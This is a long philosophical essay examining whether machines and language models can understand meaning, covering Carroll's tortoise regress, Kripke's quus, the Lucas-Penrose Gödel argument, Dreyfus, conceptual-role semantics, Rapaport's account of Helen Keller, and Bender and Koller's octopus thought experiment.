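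The Chinese room argument does not prove Searle's general conclusion that no program could ever be enough for understanding. To reach that conclusion, he must either infer from the man's ignorance that nothing else in the room understands, or assume that syntax can never produce semantics, even in a running machine of any complexity. A functionalist can consistently deny both. She must then answer Searle's question about what he has in the case of English that he lacks in the case of Chinese, and why nobody could give it to a machine. Several of his critics answered that the man lacks contact with the things the symbols stand for, which concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough by itself. Searle's own answer was the biology of the brain, and he left it to others to find out which part of it matters.

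## Can understanding consist in following rules?

The man in Searle's Chinese room can follow the rules for handing back Chinese symbols because they are written in English, which he understands. But if following a rule always requires understanding it first, understanding cannot consist entirely in following rules, because some understanding would have to come before any rule-following. Philosophers have developed this argument in several ways, and they disagree about whether it raises a problem only for computers or for people as well.

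### The tortoise and the notebook

An early version is a comic dialogue from 1895 by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, who was also an Oxford logician. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles write two steps from a proof by Euclid in his notebook, along with the conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
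- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because he does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that too. The tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it down as C, but then asks why he should accept Z on the strength of these three premises. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise has him write that down as D. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

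Nobody published a response to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*). Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms to get from one statement to another. C looks like such a rule, but once Achilles has written it down, it is only one more statement to reason from. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

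The same thing can happen in a computer. Suppose a program at the gas plant stores two lines of text, "If the pressure is above 5 bar, close the valve" and "The pressure is 6 bar." Storing these lines won't close the valve, and neither will adding a third that reads "If the first two lines are true, close the valve", or a thousand more like it. The valve closes only if the machine also has a routine that finds lines of this form and carries out the second half of the first one. Every working computer has routines like this, and they run because of how its circuits work, so the machine never gets stuck as Achilles does.

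A person, like a machine, must at some point draw a conclusion without consulting another premise. One might object that Achilles sees that Z follows, whereas the machine merely does what its circuits make it do. Achilles does see it, but if seeing it means having a further thought, "Z follows from A and B", the tortoise can grant that thought too and still ask why he should go on to Z. So the regress isn't a special problem for machines. It refutes the idea that anyone's understanding could be just a store of statements, however large. But escaping the regress doesn't show that a machine understands, since the relay escapes it too.

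### Plus and quus

Another difficulty is saying which rule somebody is following. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learnt to write out the series that goes up by two. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When we protest, he says he went on in the same way as before. He has understood the instruction as we would understand "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000" and so on. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both rules. We could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he might interpret that one strangely too.

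Saul Kripke worked this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (If you have, a larger limit would work, because you have only added finitely many numbers.) Kripke defined a function called "quus". If both numbers are below 57, x quus y is the same as x plus y. Otherwise, x quus y is 5. For example, 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as 20 plus 30. All the sums you have ever done therefore fit quus as well as they fit plus.

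Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you always meant quus, a function that gives 5 for these two numbers. This is obviously crazy, but Kripke asked what fact about you makes it false.

Having a method in mind doesn't answer the sceptic. Suppose you add 68 and 57 by counting out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then counting the whole heap. The sceptic can reply that by "count" you might have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the heap was made from two smaller ones and one of those had 57 or more marbles in it, in which case the answer is 5. Kripke gave two reasons why it doesn't help to say instead that you were always disposed to answer 125. First, your dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you had read them. Second, some people are disposed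 to forget to carry the one, and we say that they add badly, not that they are correctly calculating some other function. What somebody would answer is therefore different from what they ought to answer, given what they mean.

The question of which rule is being followed arises in practice with machines. A simple adding circuit that stores its results in eight binary digits can't store a number above 255. Given 200 and 100, it produces 44, which is 300 minus 256. We could describe the circuit as adding with a fault, or as correctly doing a different kind of arithmetic in which the numbers start again from 0 after 255. The circuit is the same either way, so we would look in the designer's manual to find out which description is right. Kripke likewise argued that a machine's behaviour can't settle which function it computes, because the machine might break down, and what counts as a breakdown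 depends on what the designer intended.

The sceptic can also ask what made it true that the designer meant plus and not quus when she wrote the manual. If there is no answer, the argument that machines lack rules of their own applies equally to people. If there is an answer, it might apply to machines too. David Lewis, for example, thought that some functions are more natural than others, so addition is a better interpretation of what we do than quus. If he was right, addition is also a better interpretation of what many computer programs do.

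Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that no fact about a person considered in isolation determines what she means. We say that a child means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* uses a similar reading to argue that only the human side of a conversation with a language model has standards of right and wrong, since people do all the assessing and take all the responsibility. But on this reading an isolated human has no such standards either, so what matters is whether a machine could take part in the practice of correcting and being answerable. The paper leaves open whether future institutions might allow that.

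*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Wittgenstein. It holds that understanding a language requires only the ability to adapt to new linguistic tasks without help, rather than repeat things learnt by heart. In late 2022, it judged that no program yet met this standard but that programs similar to the existing ones could. Both positions are consistent with what Kripke showed about quus, so we need another argument to choose between them.

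### A truth the machine cannot prove

An argument from mathematical logic does apply specifically to machines. It starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system has axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic.

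Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a statement about numbers. He could then construct an arithmetical sentence, G, which under the code amounts to "G has no proof in this system." If the system proved G, it could also prove by arithmetic that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the denial of G. The system would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true.

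Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, he reasoned, so it has only a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system, and they don't include that system's Gödel sentence, G. But we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that a mind can do something the machine can't.

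Lucas pointed out that adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the result is a different machine, with a different G that it can't prove. Adding a routine that keeps producing and accepting new sentences of this kind doesn't help either, because the routine is part of the machine, and the machine as a whole has a G of its own. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to move first, by offering a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

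The argument is attractive because we seem to accept G by understanding it, not by deriving it from the rules. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he had not used a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and directly about machines. Gödel's theorem, he said, gave him "something more". Turing's theorem identifies a question that the machine cannot answer, whereas Gödel's also provides a truth that we apparently recognise but the machine cannot derive.

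Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950, stating it in terms of his own theorem. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, one can describe a second machine and ask "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", with the description chosen so that the first machine either answers wrongly or never replies. Turing admitted that seeing a machine fail this way makes us feel superior. But he said that people also get plenty of questions wrong, and that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. He also pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

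Lucas had a fair reply to the point about the single victory. He claimed only that minds are different from machines, not better, and one difference from each proposed machine is enough to show that they are different. He had more trouble with the lack of proof.

### Do we know that we are consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that this conditional is all we can prove, and that the machine can prove it too. To assert G itself, we have to know that the system is consistent. Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

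This may not matter for a small, well-studied system, because we can have good reasons from outside it to trust that it is consistent. But Lucas's opponent claims that we are the system. To see that our own G is true, we would have to know that our own reasoning is consistent, and if we are machines we can't prove that. Lucas can't reply that we aren't machines, because that is what he set out to show. Krajewski (2020), a critic of the argument, holds that our inability to prove our own consistency does follow from Gödel's theorems.

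Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including G. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes rather than policies, since we drop them when we notice them and don't assert just anything. That's true, but we might hold a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which assumes that for any condition there is a set of the things that meet it. This seemed obvious until logicians considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

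Lucas still thought that we may reasonably assert our own consistency. He argued that we have resolved to get rid of any contradiction we find, and that we must assume we are consistent to think at all. Even if we must, the assumption could be false. And a resolution to correct errors shows only that we would correct the ones we found. Giving a machine the same policy would not show that it was consistent.

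C. H. Whiteley wrote a sentence that puts Lucas in the machine's position: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The rest of us can see that it's true and say so, but only because the sentence is about him and not about us. Nobody would conclude that we have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Paul Benacerraf objected that we might be machines whose program is too complicated for us to grasp, in which case we couldn't work out our own G. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him. They could help him write G down, because constructing it from a complete description of a system is routine. Judging whether the system is consistent is much harder. If somebody gave Lucas a billion numbers and said they described his brain, he might in time produce the right G and still not know whether to believe it.

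### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a new form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the new form in steps that it takes from David Chalmers. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
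2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the statement that I am F.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. On the supposition that I am F, my reasoning now has no resources beyond those of F′. So I both can and can't establish the sentence.
6. Therefore no formal system captures my reasoning.

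Penrose infers F's soundness from his own, so he does not need to inspect F to judge whether it is consistent. But his contradiction follows from two assumptions, that he is F and that he knows he is sound, and he gives no reason to reject the first rather than the second. Chalmers thought the second was the weak point and tried to show that it leads to a contradiction by itself.

Mathematicians are also wrong fairly often. Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct errors like this by their own standards, and that his argument needs only the results they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. Kempe's readers presumably thought they had checked the proof, and if "unassailable" means "will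 never turn out to be wrong", nobody can be sure which results are unassailable.

Penrose went on to propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that explaining it will require new physics. He thought he had other grounds for this, but most of its support came from the Gödel argument. Chalmers added that it is no easier to see why a quantum process should give rise to consciousness than why a computation should.

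Gödel himself said more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, and so concluded that the mind surpasses any machine. But Gödel's theorem does not settle which possibility is true.

### Does it matter that machines now do mathematics?

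Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. Later models have done much better.

These results do not affect Lucas's argument. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he needed only one sentence for each machine that the machine cannot prove. No benchmark can test for that, since its problems are ones its creators can solve, and none includes a model's own Gödel sentence. The results do count against a weaker claim that many people took from Penrose, that advanced mathematics requires insights no computation could supply, because a computation found these answers. A follower of Penrose can say that the model found them without understanding them, but he then has to explain what non-computational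 understanding contributes if a system can find these answers without it.

Language models also show why it's risky to treat a machine as a formal system for proving truths. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, and noted that a machine in perfect working order might do nothing but type "0 = 1". A model's processor can follow the rules of arithmetic exactly while the model asserts something false or contradicts what it wrote a page earlier. Gödel's theorem applies to the whole set of a model's assertions only if they are consistent, and they usually aren't. The same is largely true of people. Dennett complained in 1972 that Lucas seemed to picture human beings as creatures that sit around uttering theorems, when they actually joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense.

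### Dreyfus and the sense of relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers would fail at everyday understanding. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticised the assumption that all intelligent human behaviour consists in applying rules to facts. He traced it back to Socrates, who demanded a definition of piety that he could use to judge any action, and to Plato, who thought that cooks working by taste had no real knowledge because they couldn't state what they knew. Dreyfus thought that people normally act as these cooks did, using knowledge they can't state.

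The AI programs of the time relied on facts and rules that researchers had written out by hand. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence. He told anyone who doubted these figures to multiply them by ten. Minsky recognised that it would be hard to find the right fact among so many. Dreyfus suspected that the difficulty came from dividing knowledge into separate facts. To recognise a chair, he said, we have to understand how it relates to other objects and to people, which involves the shape of our bodies, the custom of having furniture and the fact that we get tired.

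On the night of the fire, the engineer at the gas plant knows thousands of things about the tank, including its colour and who painted it. She notices the fire and the open valve without first checking that each of the other facts is irrelevant. A program with a list of facts would need rules to pick out the relevant ones, and then a way to tell which of those rules were relevant that night. This is Carroll's regress again, in a form that Dreyfus credited to Wittgenstein.

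Dreyfus agreed that the regress has to stop somewhere for people and machines alike, since people do manage to talk. He thought that for a person it stops when the meaning of a rule is evident in the situation. A computer, in his view, isn't in a situation, so it has to start from data that need no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card, and apply strict rules from there. He compared this to a baby gull that feeds when it sees a red spot. He found it implausible that human behaviour as a whole could be like that, though he admitted that this didn't prove it false.

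Dreyfus's best example is the sentence "The idea is in the pen." In a conversation about promising authors, we understand it at once, although it sounds odd. A program with rules about what fits into a playpen, a pigpen and a fountain pen can only reject the sentence, because an idea has no size, or make a wild guess. We could add a rule for this case after the program has failed, but then it would always lag behind human speakers. We could also try to give it rules in advance for how to break the rules, but Dreyfus thought that speakers could break those too and still count on being understood.

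Turing anticipated part of this. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which we can consciously act on, from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that apply to our bodies. A being without a complete set of rules could still be governed by such laws, and so might still be a kind of machine.

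Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system obeys physical laws and that a computer could in principle simulate it. He replied that such a computer would be processing information about chemicals in the brain, not about pens or authors, which was not what AI researchers meant when they compared thinking to a program. He described their plans fairly, but Turing's point still holds. If the simulation produced the right answer about the pen, a computer would have dealt with the phrase without having any rule about it.

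### Networks without rulebooks

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. They worked in small, tidy domains, and researchers never managed to extend them to ordinary life by writing down enough facts. Neural networks succeeded with language without anyone writing down facts such as what fits into a pen. What a network has learnt about pens is spread through the numbers adjusted in training, where it is hard to read. Turing had foreseen this too, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

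A network on a digital computer still follows rules in the sense that the processor multiplies and adds exactly as instructed, but these are rules for arithmetic and contain nothing about fires or authors. After making its mistakes in training, a network can handle sentences it has never encountered without an explicit rule for each one or a blind guess. Dreyfus assumed that a computer had only those two options. Current language models can easily explain, for example, "The idea is in the pen."

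Dreyfus also said that for a computer every piece of data always has the same value. This is still true of a language model's input, where a given word is the same string of numbers in every sentence, but a few steps later the numbers depend on the rest of the sentence. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* describes how a network called BERT starts with a mixture of the meanings of "bank" and turns it into a representation of the one that fits the sentence. The same article reports that one part of an earlier translation network had apparently come to specialise in working out which noun a pronoun refers to, though no engineer had designed it to do so.

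His claim that skill and a sense of relevance are not made of explicit rules has held up well, and the success of networks is some evidence for it. But it does not follow, as he concluded, that digital computers can't have them. A system can run on strict rules at one level and have abilities at another that nobody could write as rules. The engineer's nerve cells, for example, obey the laws of chemistry without containing a rule about fires.

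Dreyfus thought that his criticism also applied to neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart welcomed them as an alternative to explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. A new case resembles any set of examples in countless ways, so a network would have to share our sense of which resemblances matter. The brothers thought it might need a body and needs like ours to acquire that sense. Kripke's problem about the pupil arises here too, because a network's training fits many ways of continuing, only some of which are ours. Language models generalise as we do far more often than the brothers expected. But they learnt from text written by people with bodies and needs, so Dreyfus could say that they reproduce our sense of what matters without having one of their own.

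## Can symbols get their meaning from their relations to one another?

Some philosophers think that a symbol gets its meaning largely from its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links it to other symbols. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block were two of the main defenders of this view, called conceptual-role semantics. Language models learn from text, where words occur only alongside other words. This looks like a hopeless way to learn what words mean if a word's meaning depends on the thing it stands for, but less so if meaning comes largely from conceptual role.

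The view works best for a word like "and". Someone who is willing to infer "It is raining" from "It is raining and it is cold", and to infer the combined statement from the two separate ones, knows what "and" means. She doesn't need to be shown an object that the word stands for. Block applied the idea to the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration. We learn the three terms together, by learning how each depends on the others, though the equation doesn't quite define any of them. It means something to us even though most of us can't say what mass ultimately is.

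Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, extend this to ordinary objects such as postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. These would all be stamps, roughly because somebody pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards appeared, we knew right away that we could buy stamps with them, because the meaning of "stamp" was already linked to that of "payment".

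Neither Harman nor Block thought links between symbols were enough to give them meaning. Harman counted a symbol's connections with perception, action and the surrounding world as part of its role. Block thought meaning had two parts, a role inside the head and a relation to things outside it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that inferential roles need some interaction with the world, as when somebody points and says "this is a cat". The computer scientist William Rapaport gives symbols a larger role, since he thinks understanding consists in manipulating a large enough network of them, some of which stand for words and some for things.

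### Helen Keller at the pump

Rapaport calls his theory syntactic semantics. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) distinguishes syntax, which relates symbols within one set, from semantics, which relates that set to something else. The engineer's head contains only representations of the word "tank" and of the tank itself, and both are patterns of nerve activity. If we put all these representations into one set, the link between the word and the thing becomes a relation within that set, and so counts as syntax. Rapaport argues that a computer could have the same arrangement.

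His main example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in 1882, at nineteen months old. By the time she was six, she had her own signs. She pulled people to mean "come", and when she wanted to hunt for eggs, she put her doubled hands on the ground to show something round in the grass. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived on 3 March 1887 and soon gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand. Keller copied the movements and was proud of getting them right, but she later called this "monkey-like imitation" and wrote that she hadn't known words existed.

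Keller quickly learnt to associate spellings with things. Sullivan had taught her "cake", and when Sullivan tried to teach her "card", Keller spelled "c-a", stopped to think, made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to get some cake. Around 20 March she was mixing up "mug" and "milk", pointing to the mug when she spelled "milk" and miming drinking when she spelled "mug". Rapaport suggests that she may have associated each spelling with the whole event of drinking from a mug. By 1 April she had 25 nouns and four verbs, but Sullivan still thought she had no idea what the spelling meant.

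On 5 April, Sullivan took Keller to the pump and had her hold a mug under the spout. As cold water filled the mug and ran over one of her hands, Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller dropped the mug and stood still, then spelled the word several times. She asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and then for Sullivan's. Within a few hours she had learnt 30 new words.

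Keller had already been using words to get things, so Rapaport asks what was new at the pump. He answers with SNePS, a program that stores beliefs as a network of nodes joined by labelled lines. Before the pump, he suggests, Keller's mind was like a network in which one node stands for water, another stands for the word "water", and a line labelled "name" connects them. The program can use this connection to produce the sentence "Water is wet". But it can have beliefs only about nodes, not about labels, so it has no belief that "water" is the name of water. After the pump, the network also has a node for the concept of a name, so the program can believe that "water" is the name of water. It can also ask for the name of anything else it has a node for, as Keller did all the way back to the house.

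This is a good account of what Keller learnt, but she had an advantage over the man in the Chinese room. She had known water all her life by touch and taste, and at the pump she learnt that it had a name. Rapaport agrees that things have to be familiar before words can get their meaning from them. So her story shows how words can attach to a world that somebody already knows, but not how a network could come to be about a world.

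Rapaport replies that Keller's feeling of cold water was itself only a pattern of nerve signals. People object that his network is closed, like a dictionary that defines every word by other words. He answers that the brain is closed in the same way, because everything we get from the world ends up as nerve firings, and yet we understand. He argues that more symbols must be enough for understanding, since they are all a brain ever gets. But a description of Keller's nerve firings leaves out that water caused some of them. That cause may be part of what made the firings about water, and if so, a computer would need more than a network with the same pattern for its symbols to be about water.

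The network view also makes it hard to say when two people mean the same thing, an objection Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against such theories. If every link contributes to a word's meaning, Keller and Sullivan never meant quite the same thing by "water", because only Sullivan linked it to the sight of a lake. Rapaport answers that people negotiate, and that their meanings need only match well enough for them to go on talking. If someone mentions John Williams the conductor and a friend thinks of John Williams the guitarist, they will usually discover the mistake and can sort it out.

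### Is the network really in the machine?

All this assumes that a computer really contains symbols with relations between them. Searle granted this in 1980, but ten years later, in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", he argued that nothing has syntax except in relation to somebody who treats it as symbols. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program. If the wall was big enough, he added, it was running every program, including any that the brain might run.

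Suppose, as a smaller example, the valve program at the gas plant has two states, "open" and "shut", and over three seconds it goes from open to open to shut. We record what the molecules in the wall do during the same three seconds. We label their arrangements in the first two seconds "open" and their arrangement in the third "shut". Under this description, the wall has run the valve program. Hilary Putnam gave a more careful version of the argument in 1988, for any ordinary physical object and any program of a simple type.

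David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that running a program requires much more than going through a sequence of states that we can label afterwards. The valve program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the pressure had passed 5 bar a second earlier, the program would have shut the valve a second earlier. Nothing in the wall corresponds to this, because we chose the labels to fit what actually happened.

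Chalmers noticed that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet even this requirement if the program's states have no parts. So he added that a program's state usually consists of many separate values, and that each value needs its own part of the machine. The parts must also affect one another as the program specifies. A computer with a thousand memory cells meets these conditions because its engineers worked hard to build it that way, but a wall almost certainly doesn't.

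This tighter definition of computation deals with Searle's example of the wall. Searle had anticipated such a change, but he thought it would still be up to us what counts as a 0 or a 1. He was right, as a simple circuit shows. The circuit has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If we let a high voltage stand for "true", the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If we let a high voltage stand for "false", the same circuit computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false.

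The causal relations in the circuit exist whether or not anyone observes them, so Searle was wrong if he meant that the structure of a computation depends entirely on the observer. But that structure doesn't determine whether the circuit computes "and" or "or". This is also a problem for conceptual-role semantics, because "and" was its strongest example.

### Three names and one relation

The same problem arises for names. Imagine a system with only three names, "compressor", "pipe" and "tank", and one other word, "feeds". It accepts two sentences, "The compressor feeds the pipe" and "The pipe feeds the tank", and rejects the other seven it can form, such as "The tank feeds the pipe" and "The pipe feeds the pipe". The table gives two interpretations of the system's words.

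| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Reversed interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "compressor" | the compressor | the tank |
| "pipe" | the pipe | the pipe |
| "tank" | the tank | the compressor |
| "feeds" | sends gas straight to | gets gas straight from |

On the reversed interpretation, "The compressor feeds the pipe" means that the tank gets gas straight from the pipe, and "The pipe feeds the tank" means that the pipe gets gas straight from the compressor. Both are true. The seven sentences that the system rejects are false on both interpretations. So the system is right about every sentence on either interpretation, and the relations between its symbols don't determine whether "tank" refers to the tank or the compressor.

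Adding more words doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose we add "The compressor has a motor". On the reversed interpretation, "compressor" refers to the tank, so "has a motor" would have to mean something that is true of the tank but not of the other two, such as "is the largest of the three". In general, we can swap any things we like, let each name refer to whatever has replaced the thing it usually names, and adjust every other word to match, without changing which sentences are true.

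Putnam used this recipe in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence stays true in exactly the same possible situations. The mathematician Max Newman had made a closely related point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection of things has any given structure, as long as there are enough of them and the relations can be chosen freely. Knowing only the structure would therefore tell us almost nothing except how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

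Adding the sentence "'Tank' refers to the tank" wouldn't settle what "tank" refers to, because it is only one more sentence in the system, and we can use the recipe to reinterpret "refers" along with everything else. The same goes for the node for names that Keller acquired in Rapaport's model. Her belief that "water" is the name of water helps her to organise her network, but it can't determine from the inside what the network is about. Rapaport accepts ("so be it") that his theory may leave meanings indeterminate in this way.

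David Lewis's answer to the quus sceptic is more promising. He thought words refer to natural things and relations where possible, and most rival interpretations of a large vocabulary are very unnatural. This would rule out Putnam's cherries but not the reversed interpretation in the table, because getting gas from something is as natural a relation as sending gas to it. A richer language would have fewer ties like this. But whether a relation is natural depends on the world, not on the symbols, so anyone who accepts Lewis's answer has to give up the idea that the symbols' relations to one another are enough to give them meaning.

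Fixing the meaning of a single word can break the tie. If something settles that "feeds" means "sends gas straight to", only one way of assigning the three names to the three parts makes the system's two sentences true. The structure can't determine what the words refer to on its own, but it can settle all the others once one is fixed.

So the argument doesn't refute Harman or Block, who allowed for connections to the world. It also applies to people, if we consider only the patterns in their brains. Since people can refer to tanks, something besides those patterns must help. One common suggestion is that tanks cause some of our thoughts about them.

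### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning from text is a story about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) ask us to imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands with a telegraph cable between them. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

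The octopus does well at small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar-looking messages, so the octopus sends the same reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what she means, and A would have discovered the deception if the bear had not killed her. When Bender and Koller gave A's problem to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

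Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. Formally, it is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker may intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the words are e and the speaker's intention about a window is i. A system trained only on text gets many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are paired, however much text it has.

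Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Suppose a model learns from all the Java programs on a large public website, without ever seeing what any of them does when it runs. We then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous but say that is the point, because someone who knows what Java means can run a Java program. When colleagues told them that such collections often include tests listing a program's inputs and correct outputs, they agreed that a system could learn something from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them as tests.

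Bender and Koller use the story to claim that the octopus doesn't know what its words refer to and that sooner or later it will therefore give useless answers. There is now evidence against the second claim, since current language models can give sensible advice about bears. Many of these models have also learnt from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller said explicitly that their argument covers only systems trained on text alone. But they also thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with the new things people say. That assumes it can't learn a method for producing replies, and a finite rulebook for the Chinese room would have needed such methods too.

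The first claim is harder to dismiss. If we put a coconut, a mango and a nail in front of the octopus, it won't be able to tell which is the coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill accept this but deny that it deprives the octopus of meaning. By "meaning" they mean conceptual role, and they treat reference as one optional part of it. "Justice" has no object that we could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but both terms mean something. The word "water" also had a meaning long before people knew that water was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill think that the octopus is in a similar position, since it knows some of the role of "coconut" but not what a coconut looks like.

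The comparison with water overstates what the octopus can do. People who knew no chemistry could still recognise water by looking at it or drinking it, whereas the octopus can't recognise anything its words stand for. Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relations between concepts lets you work out what a word refers to. This is true of a traveller in a country with unfamiliar stamps, who can watch what people buy and stick on their letters, because she already knows a letter when she sees one. The octopus doesn't, and the permutation argument shows that it can't work out what any of its words refers to from the relations alone.

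Piantadosi and Hill are more convincing about what text can teach. People's concepts influenced which words they put together, so the text they wrote contains evidence about how those concepts are related. In the same way, we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, because gravity caused them. They also mention a mathematical result that the shape of a changing system's motion in several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one of them. So we can't tell how much a model has learnt about the thinking behind the text just from the fact that it has seen only text. We have to examine how its internal states are related.

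Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "meaning". If meaning is a relation to something outside language, a model trained only on language starts at a severe disadvantage. If meaning is conceptual role, a model that has learned that people stick stamps on letters already has some of it. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) suspects that people who say language models have no semantics would, if pressed, admit that the models have inferential semantics, which relates pieces of text to one another. A model that can infer "She bought a vehicle" from "She bought a car" has some grasp of how "car" and "vehicle" are related, whether or not we call that meaning.

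The dispute over intentions is about more than terminology. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model's sentences express internal states that have conceptual roles, and that the model probably does some implicit planning when it produces them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the intentions that literal meaning requires. They also reject the reply that a model doesn't need these intentions because it defers to the people whose words it uses. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a network could still have concepts of a sort while the sentences it produces lack literal meaning.

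Rapaport's theory doesn't imply that a model trained on billions of sentences must understand them, because a network may be large and still have the wrong organisation. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), he allows that language models may not be intelligent and warns that their answers are not trustworthy. He still sees no scientific reason why AI can't succeed, since nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that some essential part of cognition is beyond computation. But the theory leaves it unclear how much is enough for understanding. Søgaard requires a model of the world to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, which excludes the relay at the gas plant, but he admits that there is no principled cut-off.

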